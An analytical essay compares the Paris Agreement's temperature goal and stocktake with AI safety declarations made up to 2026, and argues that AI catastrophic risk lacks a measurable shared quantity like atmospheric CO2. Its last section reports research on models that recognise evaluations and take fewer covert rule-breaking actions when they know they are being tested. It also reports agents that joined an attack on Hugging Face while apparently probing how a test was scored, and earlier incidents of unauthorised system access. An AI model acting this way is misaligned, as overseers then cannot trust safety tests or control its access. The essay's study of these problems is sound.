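# Does AI Risk Have an Equivalent of the 1.5–2°C Temperature Goal?

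## How climate pledges are reviewed, and what AI agreements lack

The Paris Agreement of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is a 2015 treaty under which each country writes its own climate pledge and all countries share one temperature goal. Every five years they compare the combined pledges with the goal, and then each country is due to pledge more. Scholars call this pledge and review. Several writers have proposed it as a model for governing artificial intelligence, and in the autumn of 2026 governments and AI companies signed a series of declarations that borrow parts of it.

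AI agreements have not borrowed the temperature goal from climate agreements. Climate scientists can measure how much the world has warmed and estimate how much more it would warm under a given set of pledges. There is no agreed way to measure how close the world is to an AI catastrophe, or whether it is moving closer or further away. An AI catastrophe here means an event caused or enabled by AI that brings mass death or permanent loss of human control.

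### One turn of the Paris cycle

The cycle starts from Article 2, in which the parties aim to hold the rise in global average temperature well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The treaty gives no country its own share of this collective goal, and no country can meet or miss it alone. Article 4 turns the goal into a path for emissions, which should peak as soon as possible and then fall until, in the second half of the century, removals of greenhouse gases balance what people still emit.

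Every five years each party must submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate pledge it writes for itself. The party must pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting its pledge, but Article 4 does not oblige it to meet it. A public registry holds the pledges, and common accounting rules guard against two countries counting the same emission cut.

Under Article 13, most countries report their emissions and their progress towards their pledges every two years, and technical experts review the reports. The reviewers can point out gaps in the figures, but the treaty expressly requires the process to be non-punitive.

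Under Article 14, the parties then periodically assess their collective progress in a global stocktake, which does not grade individual countries. They completed the first one in 2023 and will hold the next in 2028.

In the last step, countries submit new pledges. Under Article 4, each new pledge must draw on the stocktake's results, go beyond the country's previous pledge and reflect its "highest possible ambition". The pledges that followed the 2023 stocktake were due in 2025. A government may also raise its pledge at any time.

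The temperature goal is used in this procedure mainly at the stocktake, but the later steps depend on what the stocktake concludes. A government told that combined pledges fall short by a known amount faces a different request from one told only that everyone should try harder.

### What the first stocktake could conclude

The first stocktake ended in December 2023 at the annual UN climate conference in Dubai, after almost two years of information gathering and technical discussion. The parties concluded that they were not on track. According to their decision, fully implementing the latest pledges would bring projected warming down to between 2.1 and 2.8 °C, from the roughly 4 °C that some projections had pointed to before 2015. Limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require global emissions to fall 43% below their 2019 level by 2030 and 60% by 2035, but the pledges added up to an average cut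 of about 2% by 2030.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimates 2019 emissions at about 59 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The 43% cut needed is about 25 billion tonnes and the 2% cut pledged is about 1 billion, so the pledges fall short by roughly 24 billion tonnes in 2030. The technical report behind the stocktake estimated the shortfall at 20.3 to 23.9 billion tonnes.

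A 2% cut looks small only when compared with the 43%. The temperature goal also let the parties record an improvement in projected warming, from 4 °C to between 2.1 and 2.8 °C, though it is unclear how much of this the treaty caused, because clean energy became cheaper over the same years. The goal also gave the parties grounds for specific requests. The decision called on countries to contribute to tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, doubling the rate of improvement in energy efficiency, and moving away from fossil fuels in energy systems.

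Unlike the treaty's temperature goal, its global goal on adaptation has no number. The goal, set in Article 7, is to strengthen capacity to adapt, increase resilience and reduce vulnerability. The stocktake must review progress on this goal too, but in 2023 it produced no single figure for how far the world was from being resilient.

### The quantities AI policy works with

The numbers used in AI governance mostly describe frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such number is training compute, the total computation used to produce a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetical step on numbers with a decimal point. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Training compute is easy to compare across models, but it measures an input rather than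 an outcome.

A capability evaluation tests what a trained model can do. Evaluators might have a model try to break into a simulated computer network, or ask it questions that only a trained virologist could answer, and score the results. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses such tests to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time the people needed. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

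Each of these measures describes one model at a time, whereas global average temperature describes the condition of the whole system.

### What signatories of the AI agreements have promised

None of the main AI agreements since 2023 contains a quantified collective goal, though some come nearer to one than others.

The first of the AI agreements was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed with the European Union at a summit in England in November 2023. They recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies to address them. The declaration does not set a figure for acceptable risk. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments and companies planned to define risk thresholds at the next summit, in Paris, but TVC News reported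 that the Paris summit of February 2025 took another direction.

The number of AI agreements grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 21 September, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed it at the launch. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new international institution that would convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

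That phrase is the closest any of these agreements comes to a shared number, but the signatories did not specify a figure. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that governments would still have to negotiate the technical thresholds. Even with figures, a threshold of this kind would trigger a meeting but would not by itself settle what total level of danger the signatories were trying to stay under.

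On 29 September, US president Donald Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and one page long (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*). Each company promises four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

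Auditors check whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the accord's text as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The standard is therefore the company's own design. Auditors could pass all six companies in a year when the combined danger from them rose, because the accord has no step that adds up the results. The results would also be hard to add up, because the accord sets no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards.

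The Paris Call of 9 November, published by the Élysée as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is the most detailed of the group. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training. Signatories also agree to work on a common evaluation framework, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents and early signs of serious harm.

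If the signatories did all this, AI would have something like Article 13 of the Paris Agreement, under which countries submit comparable reports. It would still have no equivalent of Article 2, which sets the temperature goal. Readers of the planned public repository of results could learn that one model outperforms another at cyberattacks, but they would find no total level of risk to compare with a limit.

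Critics of the Paris Call have mostly focused on enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported the view of CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the call lacks enforcement power, and Libnanews (2026) noted that the French communiqué sets out no timetable or sanctions. BetaKit noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, which is surely the larger weakness. The climate treaty has no sanctions either, but it relies on a fixed calendar and a public measure of the shortfall, and the Paris Call has neither.

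The Bridgetown call is at an even earlier stage. On 23 November, at a summit hosted by the UN and Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), his hopes included comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. dpa-AFX quoted him as wanting "a common foundation for AI safety". Neither report mentions a target for the framework. At the same summit, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and he argued that agreement to its principles should be a condition of market access.

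The United States and China agreed separately, after a summit in late September, on a dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about dangerous incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US international broadcaster, that each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said, as VOA reported, that Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks includes this. A state either keeps or breaks a rule of that kind, so a stocktake would have nothing to add up.

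### The proposals for a Paris Agreement on AI

People who recommend the Paris model for AI tend to admire how it got countries to join. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, last updated in February 2025, compares the Paris Agreement with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Kyoto's parties negotiated binding emissions targets collectively, which probably discouraged some large polluters from taking part. Paris let each country set its own target and drew more than 190 parties. The article acknowledges that countries can pledge too little and free-ride on the others, and that governments hesitate to criticise anyone else's failure for fear of drawing attention to their own. It also reports that most experts who compare the two fields would rather have a monitoring body like the IPCC than a treaty. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI.

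Jared Perlo, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is harsher about the climate record. In *After Paris* (2025), published in Tech Policy Press, he notes that governments held climate conferences for 21 years before reaching an agreement whose emissions pledges are not binding, and he urges them to start serious talks on binding AI agreements at the next AI summit. He argues that disagreement about AI risk is no reason to wait, because governments began negotiating on climate in the 1990s, years before the strong consensus of 2001 on the human causes of climate change.

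That is a fair argument for starting negotiations, and climate diplomacy did begin without a temperature limit. But the argument does not help with judging the results. Both articles call the climate regime a disappointment and use temperature as evidence. The Harvard article observes that global temperatures continue to rise, and Perlo cites a twelve-month period above 1.5 °C. Scientists judge the Paris limit over decades, so one such year does not breach it. Neither article suggests a similar measure that critics could use to judge an AI agreement.

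The later proposals leave the same gap. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, a 2026 paper from the National University of Singapore's law faculty, credits the climate treaty with combining voluntary commitments, peer accountability and "shared global goals". It recommends a similar agreement for AI, with separate layers for different domains, phased in over time, and technical help for developing countries. Its abstract does not name a shared goal for AI.

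Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, made a more detailed proposal in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026), a Project Syndicate column carried by Pearls and Irritations. She would combine the flexibility of climate diplomacy with the discipline of nuclear control, arguing that governments that do not trust each other need testing, limits and verification. Her agreement would include common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reporting, shared evaluation standards, protection for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and independent testing of dangerous systems. Technical and political bodies would regularly review and strengthen each element.

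Palacio comes closest to saying how long the strengthening should continue. Her opening image is a steep curve for AI's advance above a shallow slope for society's capacity to absorb change. The gap between them is the sort of thing a stocktake would track. But she gives neither line a unit, and it is hard to see what unit would suit the lower one.

The proposals for AI agreements copy the pledges, reporting and review used for climate, but have no equivalent of the temperature goal, which let the parties in Dubai estimate their shortfall at some 20 billion tonnes of emissions. A budget for the probability of catastrophe, a ceiling on capabilities, a cap on compute or a minimum share of spending on safety might serve the same purpose for AI. If nothing can, it is unclear what a five-yearly review of AI pledges could establish.

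## Where the 2°C and 1.5°C limits came from and how they became a yardstick

The idea of a 2 °C limit began forty years before the Paris Agreement, with an economist who needed a number for a model. Scientists later informed the limit at several points, but governments made the choices. For 1.5 °C, governments asked for the main scientific assessment only after they had written the number into the treaty.

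### How the two limits reached the treaty

In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), the economist William Nordhaus set out to estimate what it would cost to limit warming. He had no estimate of the damage warming would do, so he based the limit on the past climate. He reasoned that if the world became more than 2 or 3 °C warmer than it was in the 1970s, the climate would leave the range of the previous several hundred thousand years. His model capped the concentration of CO2 at twice the pre-industrial level. He called his way of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory".

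In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define the danger. The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) proposed a definition in a 1995 statement for the first conference under the convention. It estimated that the global average temperature was 16.1 °C at the warmest point of the last interglacial period, about 125,000 years ago. It added a margin of 0.5 °C to set a tolerable limit of 16.6 °C. The average in 1995 was about 15.3 °C, or 1.3 °C below that limit. Since the world had already warmed by roughly 0.7 °C, the limit was equivalent to 2 °C above pre-industrial levels. The margin, which made up a quarter of the 2 °C, was a matter of judgement. The council also considered warming of more than 0.2 °C per decade intolerable.

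In June 1996 the European Union's environment ministers adopted 2 °C above pre-industrial levels as a guide for global policy, along with a CO2 concentration below 550 parts per million (ppm). By current estimates, a concentration near 550 ppm would probably lead to more than 2 °C of warming. That is almost double the pre-industrial concentration, which was around 278 ppm according to *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026), an international team's latest annual account of the world's CO2. The IPCC now estimates that a doubling eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C.

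The limit spread beyond Europe in 2009. G8 leaders endorsed it in July, and in December a group of leaders drafted the Copenhagen Accord, which refers to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C. No IPCC assessment had taken that view, and the panel had written in 2001 that deciding what counts as dangerous is a value judgement. The accord also did not specify a baseline for measuring the 2 °C. Several countries objected, and the full conference took note of the text without adopting it. At Cancún a year later, the conference adopted the limit, measured it from pre-industrial levels, and promised to review whether to lower it to 1.5 °C.

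That promise was a concession to the Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating group of island and low-lying countries. In 2009 the alliance had called for warming to stay well below 1.5 °C, because rising seas threatened the existence of some of its members. More than 100 countries, most of them poor, supported 1.5 °C at Copenhagen. Their dispute with the larger economies was partly about whose losses should count, so a better climate model could not have settled it.

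For the promised review, negotiators questioned more than 70 experts between 2013 and 2015. The two facilitators of these sessions rejected the idea of 2 °C as a guardrail below which warming is safe. They recommended treating it as a line to defend and considered less warming preferable, though they conceded that the science on 1.5 °C was less robust. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, helped assemble a coalition that pushed for 1.5 °C in Paris in December 2015. Negotiators settled on wording for Article 2 that included both limits. Many observers thought that the islands, in return, had accepted a decision that the treaty's article on loss and damage gives no basis for liability or compensation.

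The same conference invited the IPCC to report on 1.5 °C, which it did in October 2018. The IPCC found that 70 to 90% of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5 °C and more than 99% at 2 °C. Seas would rise about 10 centimetres less by 2100 at 1.5 °C than at 2 °C, exposing up to 10 million fewer people to the associated risks. These are good reasons to prefer 1.5 °C to 2 °C, but they would be equally good reasons to prefer 1 °C to 1.5 °C if the world had not already warmed by about 1 °C when the IPCC published the report.

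### From a temperature to a quantity of CO2

When European ministers chose the 2 °C limit in 1996, they could measure temperature but had no simple way to convert the limit into emissions. In 2009, Myles Allen and colleagues and Damon Matthews and colleagues provided a way in separate papers in *Nature*, which showed that peak warming depends mainly on the total CO2 that people have ever emitted, and very little on when they emitted it.

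The relationship is close to a straight line because two effects roughly cancel out. Each additional tonne of CO2 in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total grows, so more of each tonne stays in the air. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted warms the world by 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Warming from CO2 therefore continues until net emissions reach zero, whatever the temperature limit, hence the idea of net zero.

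Scientists also use the straight line to calculate a carbon budget, the total CO2 that people can still emit for a stated chance of staying below a temperature limit. Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026), citing the latest Global Carbon Budget, put human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025, which leaves 0.13 °C before 1.5 °C. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, that allows about 290 billion tonnes from the end of 2025. Emissions in 2026 should be 43.3 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), so roughly 245 billion would remain at the start of 2027.

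The published figure, 150 billion tonnes, is lower mostly because scientists set aside part of the remaining warming for methane and other pollutants, and for the loss of sulphur pollution, which cools the planet and is decreasing as countries clean their air. The simple calculation is useful mainly for showing how sensitive the budget is. Across the IPCC's range, 0.13 °C corresponds to 205 to 480 billion tonnes. An error of 0.03 °C in the estimate of present warming shifts the budget by about 67 billion tonnes, or eighteen months of emissions.

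Countries could stay within the same budget by cutting emissions early and slowly or late and steeply. For the simplest path, a straight line down to zero, total emissions equal half the starting annual rate multiplied by the number of years. The table applies this formula to the three budgets Portfolio reported, each for a 50% chance of staying below the limit.

| Limit | CO2 left from the start of 2027 (billion tonnes) | Years left at 2026 emissions | Net zero date on a straight-line path |
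|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 150 | 3.5 | end of 2033 |
| 1.7 °C | 510 | 12 | mid-2050 |
| 2 °C | 1,035 | 24 | late 2074 |

No government plans for the world to reach net zero by 2033. The 1.7 °C row is close to the most ambitious path that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) still considers possible, in which CO2 emissions reach net zero around 2050.

### The gap between the pledges and the path

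The last step is to compare the path with what countries have promised, which UNEP has done every year since 2010 in its Emissions Gap Report. Its analysts estimate what global emissions would be in a given year if countries carried out their pledges, then subtract that year's level on a path consistent with the temperature goal.

UNEP published its latest Emissions Gap Report on 21 October 2026, and Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces the executive summary. World emissions of all greenhouse gases were 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025. On the path with the least overshoot of 1.5 °C, they would fall 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Countries' pledges add up to cuts of 5 to 8% by 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035. Even if countries also carry out the pledges that depend on outside support, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the 1.5 °C path and 6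 billion tonnes above the path below 2 °C. The 6-billion-tonne gap is about as large as the uncertainty in the 2025 total, which is 5.5 billion tonnes either way.

The 16-billion-tonne gap would have been 25 billion tonnes on the path UNEP used a year earlier, which assumed that deep cuts began in 2020. They did not, so UNEP switched to a path that starts in 2025 and allows more warming. The revision is defensible, but it shrank the gap by 9 billion tonnes without any cut in emissions, and a reader comparing the headline figures of successive reports could mistake it for progress.

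Changes in the pledges can mislead in the same way. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reported that the gap between pledges and current policies had narrowed largely because UNEP dropped the American pledge after the United States left the Paris Agreement. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, observed that countries on course to meet their pledges typically set targets much weaker than their existing trends would deliver. Counting how many pledges are kept would therefore favor countries with weak targets.

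UNEP now projects 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6 °C if countries fulfil their pledges. The figure for pledges was 2.3 to 2.5 °C in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). In Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, report co-author Anne Olhoff attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal and to scientists revising past emissions upwards. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives almost the same figures, 2.7 °C under current policies and 2.6 °C if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. The agreement is reassuring, though NewClimate Institute, one of the two organisations behind the tracker, also contributes to UNEP's reports. The tracker's range for current policies is also wide, from 2.2 to 3.4 °C.

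### What governments, companies and courts use the limit for

The temperature limit has several uses besides this annual test of whether pledges are adequate, and one is coordination. Carlo Jaeger and Julia Jaeger argued in *Three views of two degrees* (2011) that 2 °C is best understood as a focal point, a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. On that view, the number has to be simple and prominent enough that negotiators stop arguing about the goal, even if it doesn't mark the exact point where warming becomes dangerous, and a round number of degrees does this better than a concentration in ppm.

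The temperature goal is also used to set national and corporate targets. In 2019, after the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C, the British parliament raised the country's legal target for 2050 from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate plans, used the global path for 1.5 °C to set a minimum cut in emissions from a company's own operations, equal to 4.2% of their starting level each year. Setting such targets also requires an assumption about how to share the global total, and science alone cannot determine which division is fair.

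Judges have run into that difficulty. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court considered a national carbon budget of 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. Government advisers had derived it from a limit of 1.75 °C. The country's climate law would have left less than 1 billion tonnes for the years after 2030. The court ruled that the law unfairly shifted the burden onto later years and told legislators to set targets beyond 2030. The same year a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions 45% by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024 because it found too little scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single company should cut its emissions.

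The most authoritative legal use of the limit so far is the advisory opinion that the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave the General Assembly in July 2025. The judges treated 1.5 °C, not "well below 2 °C", as the parties' agreed primary goal because the parties had resolved to pursue the lower limit at Glasgow in 2021 and Dubai in 2023. States therefore do not have complete freedom over what they pledge. Each pledge must meet the treaty's standard of ambition, and the pledges together must be capable of achieving the 1.5 °C goal. A state that fails to act with due diligence commits a wrongful act under international law and may owe reparations.

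Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the court did not assign any country a share of the remaining emissions. But it connected the collective goal to each country's individual duties. The judges could do so because they had a numerical goal, a treaty process that kept reaffirming it, and IPCC reports they could use to check whether countries' pledges were enough to meet it.

### Two criticisms of the goal

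David Victor, a political scientist, and Charles Kennel, a former director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, urged governments to abandon the limit in *Ditch the 2 °C warming goal* (2014), a comment in *Nature*. They objected politically that the goal was effectively out of reach and let governments pretend to act. A leader could endorse a limit for the distant future without consequence, because no government controls the world's temperature. They objected scientifically that average surface temperature is a poor sign of stress on the climate. It had barely risen since 1998, while the oceans, which absorb more than 90% of the extra heat, had kept warming. They proposed a set of "vital signs" instead, including CO2 concentration, ocean heat content and high-latitude temperatures.

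Stefan Rahmstorf, an ocean physicist at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, replied on the blog *RealClimate*. He argued that surface temperature fluctuates little compared with its long-term trend and is closely linked to the damage people experience. He added that ocean heat content would keep rising for centuries after surface warming stopped, so governments could not use it to tell that they had met their target.

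Later evidence favours Rahmstorf on the measurement. He and Grant Foster removed the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the temperature record and found that warming had accelerated around 2013–2014, according to Portfolio. They put the recent rate at about 0.35 °C per decade, well above what the WBGU had called intolerable. Rahmstorf is not a neutral party in this dispute, but researchers at the University of Kansas found an even faster rate, 0.40 °C per decade, for 2011 to 2025.

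The political objection has held up better. Portfolio reported UNEP's estimate that current policies give a 6% chance of staying below 2 °C this century. The Paris Agreement partly addressed the objection with its national pledges and its aim of net zero, but the pledges are still too small.

Reto Knutti and colleagues made a narrower argument in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016). They wrote that, contrary to what much of the public believes, no scientific assessment had ever defended 2 °C as a safe level, and that science alone could not determine one. They still considered global temperature the best quantity for a climate target, which puts them closer to Rahmstorf than to Victor and Kennel. But they doubted the value of arguing about the exact level, because limiting warming to 1.5 or 2 °C would require very similar decisions in the near term. They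 thought governments should agree on how to start cutting emissions.

The facilitators of the 2013–2015 review had already conceded the point about safety. The claim about near-term decisions is weaker now than in 2016. On UNEP's latest paths, emissions must fall 45% by 2035 to minimise overshoot of 1.5 °C and 24% to stay below 2 °C, so a government choosing its 2035 target would need to know which limit it was aiming for.

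### What overshoot does to the goal

UNEP concluded in October 2026 that warming will exceed 1.5 °C by more than a tenth of a degree whatever governments now do. Its lowest warming path peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. According to Argus Media's report on an earlier UNEP study, UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said that 1.5 °C remains the goal and must now be "approached from above".

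The date of the breach will be hard to determine. The IPCC defines it as the middle of the first 20-year period whose average warming reaches 1.5 °C, so scientists using only observations could not confirm a 2030 crossing until around 2040. Until then, they have to rely on projections and averages over shorter periods. The World Meteorological Organization gives a 75% chance that the average for 2026 to 2030 will be above 1.5 °C, according to the Climate Centre.

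Once warming passes 1.5 °C, the carbon budget for that limit becomes negative. UNEP's path back to 1.5 °C requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air over the century. By the IPCC's ratio, that would lower the temperature by about 0.14 °C. The gap between the peak and the goal is 0.2 to 0.3 °C, so much of the rest would have to come from cuts in methane and other short-lived pollutants. New removal technologies currently offset in a year about as much fossil CO2 as the world emits in 30 minutes, according to Julia Pongratz, who co-wrote the Global Carbon Budget and is quoted in dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). Planting forests removes more, but total removal is still far below what the path requires.

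Overshoot also gives governments more to agree on. Global Tipping Points' *Governance* recommends minimising the peak temperature, the time spent above 1.5 °C and the time taken to return. Climate Action Tracker wants warming brought down to ideally 1.2 or 1.3 °C by 2100, which is below UNEP's end point. These aims are compatible, but negotiators now have to decide how much weight to give each one, which they didn't have to do with a single limit.

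Oliver Geden, a German policy analyst, warned in *Nature* in 2015 that climate advisers were under pressure to keep the target looking feasible, and that models could do so by assuming ever larger removals of CO2. UNEP's new path is open to the same suspicion, although UNEP applied feasibility limits and stated plainly that the original path was lost. Outside readers can check the change because the old and new gaps are both measured in tonnes.

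For low-lying islands, returning to 1.5 °C in 2100 is much worse than never exceeding it. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports, from an earlier UNEP study, that sea-level rise of 5 to 10 centimetres by 2050 would double flooding across the tropical Pacific and Indian Ocean. Cooling later in the century would not restore the land. The legal position is less clear. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that UNEP regards its new path as still aligned with the Paris goal. If courts agree, a state could defend a pledge compatible with a peak of 1.8 °C, even though the International Court of Justice set the standard at 1.5 °C.

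## Why AI catastrophic risk has no equivalent of atmospheric CO2

UNEP measures the emissions gap in tonnes, which matter because they add to the concentration of CO2 in the air. That concentration is a state variable, a measurable quantity that describes the condition of a system at a given moment. It is useful to a treaty because independent parties can measure it, contributions from different countries add up, a tested relationship links it to harm, and it changes slowly enough to give warning. The danger of an AI catastrophe has none of these properties in full.

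### What CO2 offers a treaty

In 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began a continuous record of CO2 at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. His instrument shone infrared light through a sample of air, measured how much of the light the CO2 absorbed, and compared the result with a reference gas of known concentration. Two American institutions now measure CO2 there separately and agree to within a fraction of a part per million. Other governments run their own stations, so a country that distrusted the Americans could check their figures.

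Emissions from different countries add up because winds mix CO2 through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so a tonne from Poland has the same effect as a tonne from Brazil. About 7.8 billion tonnes raise the concentration by 1 ppm. The 43.3 billion tonnes that the world is expected to emit in 2026 would raise it by about 5.5 ppm if all of it stayed in the air, but oceans and forests absorb roughly half. Scientists can use this arithmetic to check whether countries' reported emissions are plausible.

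Warming rises almost linearly with total CO2 emissions, which links emissions to harm, and each new year of temperature data tests that relationship. Atmospheric CO2 rises by about 2.5 ppm a year, which gives governments decades of notice. Some consequences, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, could be abrupt, but they would follow a build-up that anyone could watch.

### A probability without a record

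Nobody can directly measure the risk of an AI catastrophe, because it is a probability. For common events, past frequency is a good guide to probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman, et al., 2026) gives the example of flood models, which insurers can check against flood records. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is nothing to check a model of AI risk against, and waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of the model.

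The years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the risk is low. About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the annual chance of catastrophe had been constant, four years without one would rule out only annual chances above 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the chance was below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

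Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that the problem goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, in which people know what might happen but not how likely it is. Analysts cannot list all the possible outcomes of frontier AI, and a set of probabilities makes sense only over such a list. Analysts can add a category for outcomes nobody has thought of, but they have no basis for estimating its probability.

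### Tests that a model can recognise

Testing AI models may not show how they behave in real use because some models, unlike a gas, behave differently when they are being measured. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability by asking models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then, so the gap has probably narrowed.

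In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that recognising a test changes how AI models behave. The models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were more aware of being evaluated, and more when they were less aware. A model that passes a safety test may therefore be safe, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

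An extreme example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some 1,200 AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that these agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

Testers can miss a model's harmful behaviour even when the model isn't trying to hide it. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) cite a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. They concluded that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence than a low reading on a gas analyser.

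### From one model to the total danger

Suppose ten developers each release an AI model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the models fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If they share a flaw and always fail together, it is 1%. Developers train similar models on similar data, so the actual chance is probably between these two figures, but no one knows where. The same problem arises when estimating the risk from a single AI model. Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

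Some contributions to total AI risk are negative. A defender who uses a new model to repair software reduces the danger from everyone else's models, so the same release can increase risk in one place and reduce it in another.

Scoring each AI system would not provide an equivalent of atmospheric CO2. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), rating a system's capability, autonomy, external access, persistence and strategic competence from 0 to 1 would not put these factors on a shared scale or show how much weight each deserves. A score of 0.6 for autonomy would not be comparable to a score of 0.6 for persistence.

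The environmental damage from energy-hungry data centres is one AI harm that does accumulate, because most of it comes from CO2. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this damage as linear and cumulative, with no single event that sets it off.

AI risk also lacks an established link between a measurable quantity and harm. Evaluators can measure a model's capabilities, but Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. Whether a capability leads to deaths also depends on the user's motives, the target's defences and the developer's safeguards, any of which can change while the model stays the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that developers may test a model with fewer tools or attempts than its users will have, and that many safeguards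 have no track record in real use.

The few experiments on this link are hard to generalise. In a 2024 RAND study that Carpenter and colleagues discuss, teams of researchers role-played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The result applies to those teams and the models of that time, and does not show whether the same people would succeed with a later model. By contrast, the IPCC's ratio of 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 holds regardless of who emits it.

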